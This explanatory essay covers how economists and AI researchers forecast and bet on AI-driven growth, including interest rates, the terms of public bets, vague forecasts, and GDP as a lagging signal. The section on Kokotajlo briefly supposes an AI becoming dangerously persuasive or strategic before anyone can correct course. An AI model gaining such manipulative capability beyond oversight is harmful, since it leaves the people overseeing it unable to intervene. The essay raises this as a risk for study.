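Survey respondents lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong, while investors can lose a great deal. Some economists therefore look for growth expectations in interest rates. As in Trammell and Jones's welfare measure, a high rate suggests that people expect an extra dollar to become less useful to them. People who expect to be much richer therefore save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. The standard equation is

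*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.
- *ρ* is the discount rate, as in that measure.
- *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption per person.
- *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply this equation to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). If *ρ* is 1 percent and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. They argue that fear of a catastrophe caused by AI would also raise rates, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

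Long-term real rates have been far below these levels. In October 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 1.8 percent a year above inflation over ten years and 2.5 percent over 30. With the same *ρ* and *γ*, a rate of 2.5 percent implies expected growth of 1.5 percent. That month, Cunningham noted that real rates had not risen as Chow and his co-authors would predict, though he considers asset prices hard to interpret.

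Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they consider it very unlikely. Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 30 percent after ten years and stay there. The table applies the same equation to a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end, with all rates continuously compounded.

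| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | Real interest rate on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point to the annual interest rate on a 30-year bond. If growth jumped, the bond's owner would be so rich that the payment would hardly matter, so the bond's price today depends almost entirely on the chance that growth doesn't jump. A 10 percent chance of a jump therefore lowers the price by about 10 percent, which changes the annual rate only slightly over 30 years. The economists' 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress would be very hard to detect in bond prices, even if every investor agreed with that estimate and expected such progress to lead to 30 percent growth.

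Investors could also be wrong. Few may have thought seriously about AI that can do most work, and there is no historical example to learn from. Anyone who expects much higher rates can profit by betting against long-term bonds, which should help correct their price. But such a bet could lose money for years before it paid off, and it would pay most when the investor was already rich and had less need for the money.

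The link between growth and interest rates also depends on savers sharing in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, other savers might expect their consumption to rise little or not at all. Workers who feared losing their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. With the values above, savers who expected their consumption to fall 2 percent a year would accept a real rate of −1 percent, however fast GDP was growing. Everyone's consumption can also lag behind GDP if firms have to invest a large share of output to produce the growth. And new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable to people even after they become much richer.

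Real rates also move for reasons unrelated to long-term growth, including central bank policy, government borrowing and demand for safe assets. The ten-year US real rate rose from about −1 percent at the end of 2021 to about 1.6 percent a year later, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Under the equation, that increase would imply a rise of 2.6 percentage points in expected growth, more than the gap between the economists' overall forecast and Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also raise rates, even if the AI they run never speeds up growth.

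## Bets and public forecasts: what their terms specify

Bond prices reflect growth expectations only indirectly. Several economists and AI researchers have bet on growth itself, so they had to write down what would count as winning. Their terms differ so much that optimists could win one bet and lose another in the same future.

### The 15 percent bet

The largest bet concerns the United States. Ben Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill negotiated it on X in mid-August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the final terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise Moll's side wins. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie, who works at Google DeepMind, and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

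The figures come from BEA's public quarterly series for real GDP per person, so population growth doesn't help the fast-growth side. If the population grew 0.5 percent a year, total real GDP would have to grow about 15.6 percent. The terms count only humans as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Without this clause, adding millions of AI systems to the population count could lower measured GDP per person even while total output grew rapidly.

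The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure up to one year before the quarter in question. Using this peak as the baseline prevents a rebound from a recession from counting as a win, but it also makes the test harder after a recession. If output per person is 5 percent below its peak, it has to grow 21 percent in the following year for MacAskill's side to win.

The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions do not reopen it. If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. This margin is wide enough for ordinary revisions. For example, when BEA raised growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, the level of output rose by only about 0.2 percent. Outside the margin, revisions can only help the fast-growth side. That side would win with a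 first estimate of 16 percent even if BEA later cut it to 13, and would also win if BEA raised a first estimate of 13 percent to 16 before the bet settled.

Because the bet relies on an official series, it is also subject to the weaknesses of BEA's index formula. If the price of AI collapsed, a single annual Fisher link could put measured growth above 15 percent when true growth was in single digits. BEA's first estimates use quarterly links and would overstate growth much less. But an annual update could introduce the annual link, and the bet would settle on that release. BEA would probably change its methods before publishing such a number, though the terms don't require it to.

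Despite its title, the bet does not require AI to cause the growth. The parties therefore will not have to argue about causes, but if MacAskill's side loses, the result will not show whether AI was less capable than expected or was very capable but failed to raise output.

The bet also doesn't test whether growth reaches double digits. If U.S. output per person grew 14 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up 2.5 times as high, and Moll would still win. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over a similar period, so Moll could win the bet even if the forecast in his essay proved badly wrong.

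Others have joined the bet since August. Noah Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026) quotes a 1 September post by Moll announcing that Alex Imas had joined his side, Albanie had raised his stake on the other side, and the pot had grown from $300,000 to $425,000. At the same odds, the extra money would be $100,000 from Imas and $25,000 from Albanie. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. By then Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice his original amounts.

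Smith points out that the fast-growth side is mostly AI researchers and the other side mostly economists. He also describes the fast-growth side as forecasting 15 percent growth, far above the 5.3 percent that AI experts forecast in the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey. The two numbers are not comparable, because the 5.3 percent is a median forecast for a five-year average, while someone who takes this bet need only think that a single year of 15 percent growth is likelier than the odds imply.

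### Barnett's bets on world output

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the GATE paper, made two bets that growth would become explosive within two decades. One was with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance of this, and the other was with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product (GWP) in any single year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, and Davidson uses the same rate.

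Caplan explains his scepticism by asking how GWP could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. The written terms require a rise of just over 30 percent, so his summary makes the bet sound much safer for him than it is. His point about permits still applies, but with less force. In the same post, he concedes that Barnett will probably win their separate bet about AI, so he evidently doubts AI's economic effects more than the technology.

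A world measure prevents a boom in one country from settling the bet, but it requires a rule for adding up countries' output. The printed terms of Caplan's bet do not specify a data source. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 15 percent at purchasing power parity, which values every country's output at common prices. If all other countries grew 3 percent, US output would have to grow 111 percent in a year for Barnett to win at market exchange rates, and 183 percent at purchasing power parity. Statistics for 2042 will come out after the deadline, and GWP estimates change for years afterwards.

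Under Sanders's bet, Barnett can also win if world primary energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. Energy consumption doesn't need to be adjusted for inflation, and it could reveal a huge expansion of machinery that GDP statistics missed. But it could also pass the threshold without much economic growth, for instance if companies used enormous amounts of energy on computing that proved to be worth little. The terms also need to name a data source, because some agencies count solar power as the electricity generated, while others count it as the larger amount of fuel a power station would have burned to produce that electricity.

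### Karnofsky and Caplan's bet

Caplan's other bet on growth is with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible that real GWP was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy drastically but is undecided whether the change will be good, so a catastrophe also counts as a win for him.

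Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2 percent a year. If gross world product grows 3 percent a year until 2034, it must then grow 11.5 percent a year for ten years to quadruple. Growth at the 1960s pace of about 5 percent a year would multiply output by 2.7 in 20 years. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period.

Comparing levels makes short booms and rebounds almost irrelevant, which suits a forecaster who is sure about the eventual outcome but not the timing. However, the bet may take until 2044 to settle. It also combines two very different outcomes, so Karnofsky's willingness to take it does not show how likely he thinks fast growth is.

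The most unusual term requires Caplan to judge GWP "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of cases such as AI systems building large quantities of things in outer space, outside any country and not for people. Official statistics would probably omit this production, but Caplan has agreed to count it. The word "plausible" also favours Karnofsky, because Caplan does not have to be convinced that output quadrupled.

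But Caplan is both a party to the bet and its judge, and nobody can look up conceptual GWP. In Epoch AI's *economics of ai*, Trammell warns that "real GDP is not a quantity", and over two decades of rapid change the choice of prices could decide the outcome. Suppose AI services are 1 percent of spending in both 2024 and 2044, their quantity rises 400-fold, and the quantity of everything else rises 80 percent. Caplan could then defend either verdict, because output is 5.8 times as large at 2024 prices, which means Karnofsky wins easily, but only 1.8 times as large at 2044 prices, which means he loses.

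### Three bets on the same future

The next table shows who would win in five invented futures. For simplicity, US output per person and GWP grow at the same rate in each future, and growth is 3 percent in every year not mentioned.

| Path of output | Does MacAskill win? | Does Barnett beat Caplan? | Does Karnofsky win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% growth in 2031 only | Yes | No | No |
| 35% growth in 2040 only | No | Yes | No |
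| 14% growth every year from 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| A 65% fall in 2035 | No | No | Yes |
| 35% growth every year from 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the economy sustains double-digit growth for 18 years, yet two of the three optimists lose. The first two rows each have only one year of fast growth, which could be a level effect, and a different optimist wins in each. The outcome of one of these bets therefore may not show whether the economy has sustained double-digit growth.

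### Why the odds are not a probability

MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000. If a dollar is always worth the same to him, he breaks even when the chance of winning is 20 percent, which is the "implied probability" given in the terms. Barnett's bets are also at 4 to 1. Karnofsky's odds are 5 to 1, which gives an implied probability of 17 percent.

Even on this simple view, the terms imply only that MacAskill should believe the chance is above 20 percent and Moll should believe it is below. They do not give either person's actual estimate.

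The break-even probability also changes if money is worth less to people in a future with fast growth. Under the assumption the previous section used for interest rates (*γ* = 1), an extra dollar is half as useful to someone twice as rich. If fast growth would make the bettors *m* times as rich as they would otherwise be, the break-even probability at odds of 4 to 1 becomes 1 / (1 + 4/*m*).

| Wealth with fast growth, relative to wealth without it | Break-even at 4 to 1 | Break-even at 5 to 1 |
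|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 17% |
| 1.13 times | 22% | 18% |
| 2 times | 33% | 29% |
| 4 times | 50% | 44% |
| 10 times | 71% | 67% |

The 1.13 in the second row is the ratio of income after one year of 15 percent growth to income after one year of 2 percent growth. Moll's bet settles immediately, so the winners would be only a little richer by then, and 22 percent may be close to the true boundary. But if they expected the boom to continue and make them four times as rich over the rest of their lives, the prize would immediately matter less to them. MacAskill would then need to believe the chance was above 50 percent, and Moll could sensibly take the other side even if he thought it was 40 percent.

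Moll's bet and Karnofsky's are indexed to consumer prices, which protects the purchasing power of the stakes but doesn't adjust for the winner's greater wealth. The stakes in Barnett's bet with Caplan are in shares, because Caplan thought $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him the value of $2,000 of the S&P 500 bought in July 2023. If Barnett loses, he owes Caplan the value of $500 of it. If the shares rise 20-fold with explosive growth and fourfold without it, Caplan pays $40,000 or receives $2,000, which is 20 to 1 in dollars. If explosive growth also makes the two men five times as rich, the break-even probability returns to 20 percent. Stakes in shares adjust for greater wealth only if the companies in the index benefit from the boom.

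MacAskill instead chose that, if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. The value of that gift depends on whether such work can still help once growth has reached 15 percent, rather than on MacAskill's wealth.

Bettors may also want publicity or doubt that the other side will pay. Moll's bet has no escrow, so payment depends on the participants' reputations. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, whose author would side with Moll, describes the disagreement as genuine. The size of the stakes supports that reading, because Ho's $200,000 is hard to explain as publicity, although it is no more informative about his exact probability than Moll's $40,000.

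### What public forecasters leave out

Most people who make public forecasts never negotiate terms with an opponent. The table lists several forecasts reported by Moll and Imas, EconoTimes and other sources, along with what someone would need to know to check each one. It includes two forecasts from economists for comparison.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
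| Dario Amodei | AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year | An annual rate | Country, dates, duration, probability |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30 percent a year "and beyond" is possible in the decade ahead | An annual rate and a rough period | Measure, region, duration, probability |
| Sholto Douglas | People should plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s | A decade | Measure, region, number of doublings, probability |
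| Jack Clark | US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 | Country, level and year | Price basis, required AI, probability |
| Gad Levanon | Growth will average 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession | GDP, an average, an end date and a condition | Starting date, probability |
| Peter McCrory | AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 points | Measure, country and type of AI | Dates, probability |

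The biggest problem with Amodei's forecast is the word "could." Even if US growth never exceeds 3 percent, it may still have been true in 2026 that AI could push it to 15 percent, so no outcome would prove him wrong. The forecast would be more informative if it gave a probability, even one as low as 5 percent.

Douglas's phrase is even vaguer, because it can be read in at least two ways. If output doubles twice during the 2030s, it grows by 14.9 percent a year and ends the decade at 4 times its starting level. Moll and Imas read the phrase as a doubling every year, which would multiply output by 1,024 over the decade. Elon Musk endorsed the post without saying which reading he meant.

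Some of the forecasts make more sense once their assumptions about AI are clear. In his essay, Aschenbrenner ties 30 percent growth to the automation of all human labour and accepts that regulation and other frictions could delay it, so his forecast is more conditional than the quotation suggests. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, bases his 1.8 points on current models and the ways people already use them. Amodei, the company's chief executive, is talking about AI that does not exist yet, so the two men's figures could differ by a factor of five or more even if they agreed completely.

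In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu made their disagreement clear simply by agreeing on a definition of explosive growth and on the AI to assume before each gave a probability. Nobody can score those forecasts until such AI exists, and the two debaters named no judge to decide when it does.

Researchers who define their terms carefully in papers can be less precise in conversation. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, Ege Erdil suggests asking when growth will exceed 5 percent for "a couple of years in a row", in "maybe US GDP" or "maybe global GDP". The choice between them matters because two such years in a row would be a striking change for the United States, but world output grew more than 5 percent in both 2006 and 2007 by the International Monetary Fund's usual measure, which weights countries by purchasing power.

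### Clark's $44 trillion

Of the technologists, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most specific number. He argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The figure matches the $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to that scenario.

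A forecast that US GDP will reach $44 trillion in 2030 could describe either the model's most extreme scenario or the view of its critics, depending on the price basis and date. The model's figure is $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, at the start of 2030. Someone who saw only the headline might take it to be nominal GDP for the whole of 2030. US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so nominal growth would then have to average 7.3 percent a year. With inflation of 2.5 percent, real growth would be about 4.6 percent, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline.

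### Cunningham's compendium

Mixed measures also complicate collecting forecasts. Tom Cunningham's compendium, a draft from November 2025, is the most useful list available, with 14 entries from banks, international institutions and academic economists. Its column for "annual excess growth", the growth that AI adds, combines different measures because forecasters did not publish a common one. The table gives ten of his entries, including one from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks.

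| Forecast | Entry in the column | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07% | US TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15% | US productivity and GDP |
| International Monetary Fund | +0.2% | Productivity in Europe over five years |
| OECD, 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6% | US TFP |
| European Central Bank | +0.29% | Euro-area TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3% | Labour productivity in countries with high exposure to AI |
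| Goldman Sachs | +1.5% | US labour productivity after widespread adoption |
| BIS | +2.5% | GDP over ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | +18% | Total output growth, including growth without AI |
| Epoch AI's GATE | +30% | Total GWP growth, including growth without AI |

Mixing TFP and labour productivity figures changes the ranking of the small entries but not the overall impression. The OECD's 2024 study forecasts an extra 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, and either range could have gone in the column. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to convert them into labour productivity gains. The same conversion would raise Acemoglu's entry from 0.07 to about 0.1.

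The entries are also not independent evidence. The BIS forecast assumes that AI adds 1.5 points to annual productivity growth, based partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast. Its 2.5 percent is the resulting effect on GDP in a model with investment and links between industries. Averaging the column would therefore count Goldman Sachs's judgment twice.

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and Korinek, but this compares a 0.71 percent rise in productivity over ten years with 18 percent growth in GDP every year. It would be fairer to compare GDP over the same decade. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, output doubles in the first ten years, which leaves it 64 percent higher than if it had grown 2 percent a year. Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.56 percent over ten years, so the gap is about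 40- to 70-fold.

Shenk's quadrillion-dollar gap has a similar problem. He presents it with a chart of projected US GDP up to 2035, but a $31 trillion economy growing 30 percent a year would produce about $430 trillion a year after ten years. A quadrillion-dollar gap in US output must therefore be a sum over several years. The 30 percent growth rate also comes from GATE, which models the whole world rather than the US alone.

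Cunningham's list is still good evidence that forecasters fall into separate camps. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces his chart, which divides them into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". The gap between forecasts of an extra 0.1 points a year and an extra 15 is too large to be explained by the difference between TFP and GDP.

### Does GDP move too late to matter?

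Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, objects to using GDP to measure AI's progress. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that people who want to reduce the risks of AI should care most about the point of no return, the last moment at which they can still change the outcome. That point could come before GDP accelerates, so someone waiting for 10 percent growth would notice too late. For example, a company might use its best systems for further AI research instead of selling them, or an AI might become dangerously good at persuasion or strategy while most firms were still deciding whether to buy it.

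Official statistics add a further delay. If US growth jumped to 16 percent a year on 1 January 2030, BEA would not publish figures for a full year of it until early 2031, and MacAskill could not collect his winnings before then.

Paul Christiano, who defined takeoff speeds by GWP, gives the main reason to expect a warning. Before anyone builds AI powerful enough to overwhelm the world, someone will probably build slightly weaker AI that is still extremely valuable. Companies will want to sell it, and output should rise. His argument requires firms to adopt AI quickly relative to how fast it improves. If AI goes from useful to overwhelming in two years and firms take ten to reorganize, GDP will give little warning.

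Moll and Imas are sceptical about growth, but they unintentionally strengthen Kokotajlo's case. If they are right that GDP will lag far behind AI capabilities, slow growth over the next few years would be no reason to think that AI is weak or safe.

The objection is convincing against using GDP as an early warning, but it doesn't apply to GDP's other uses. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue, or a worker wondering how rich the country will be in 2040, cares about output itself. For earlier signs of change, Shenk recommends data that agencies already collect, including wages by occupation, surveys of how deeply firms use AI, and patents per dollar of research. If copywriters' wages fell while nurses' and electricians' wages held up, that would suggest AI was replacing only some kinds of work. These data also lag, and none of them would reveal an AI that its developer used only internally.

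### Rewriting a vague forecast

Douglas's "economic doublings" can become a forecast that anyone could check. The plural implies at least two, which gives the following version:

> There is a 40 percent chance that US real GDP in 2039 will be at least four times its highest annual level through 2029. BEA's first full-year estimate for 2039 will settle the forecast, with both GDP figures taken from that release. If the price index of any major component has fallen by more than half in a single year, the calculation will use quarterly links.

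The 40 percent is an illustration, because Douglas gave no probability. The forecast names a country, a measure, a period and a release. Comparing two levels prevents one exceptional year from deciding the result. Using the highest level up to 2029 prevents a recession in 2029 from making the target easier to reach. The clause about price indices guards against the overstatement that annual Fisher links produce when the price of AI collapses.

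A single probability can be scored, though it can't be simply right or wrong. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The 40 percent forecast would score 0.36 if output quadrupled and 0.16 if it did not. A sceptic's 2 percent forecast would score about 0.96 and 0.0004 in the same two cases.

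Since 2040 is far off, the forecaster should also give a probability for an earlier date. Steady growth would double output by 2034. If output had risen by only half, it would have to grow almost 22 percent a year over the final five years.

The forecaster can also separate the assumption about AI from the assumption about the economy. Suppose a named panel will decide at the end of 2030 whether AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The forecaster might give this a 50 percent chance, then give a fourfold rise in output a 70 percent chance if the panel says yes and 10 percent if it says no. The overall chance of a fourfold rise is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, the same as before. But if the panel said yes and output only doubled, the forecaster's poor score would come from the assumption about the economy.
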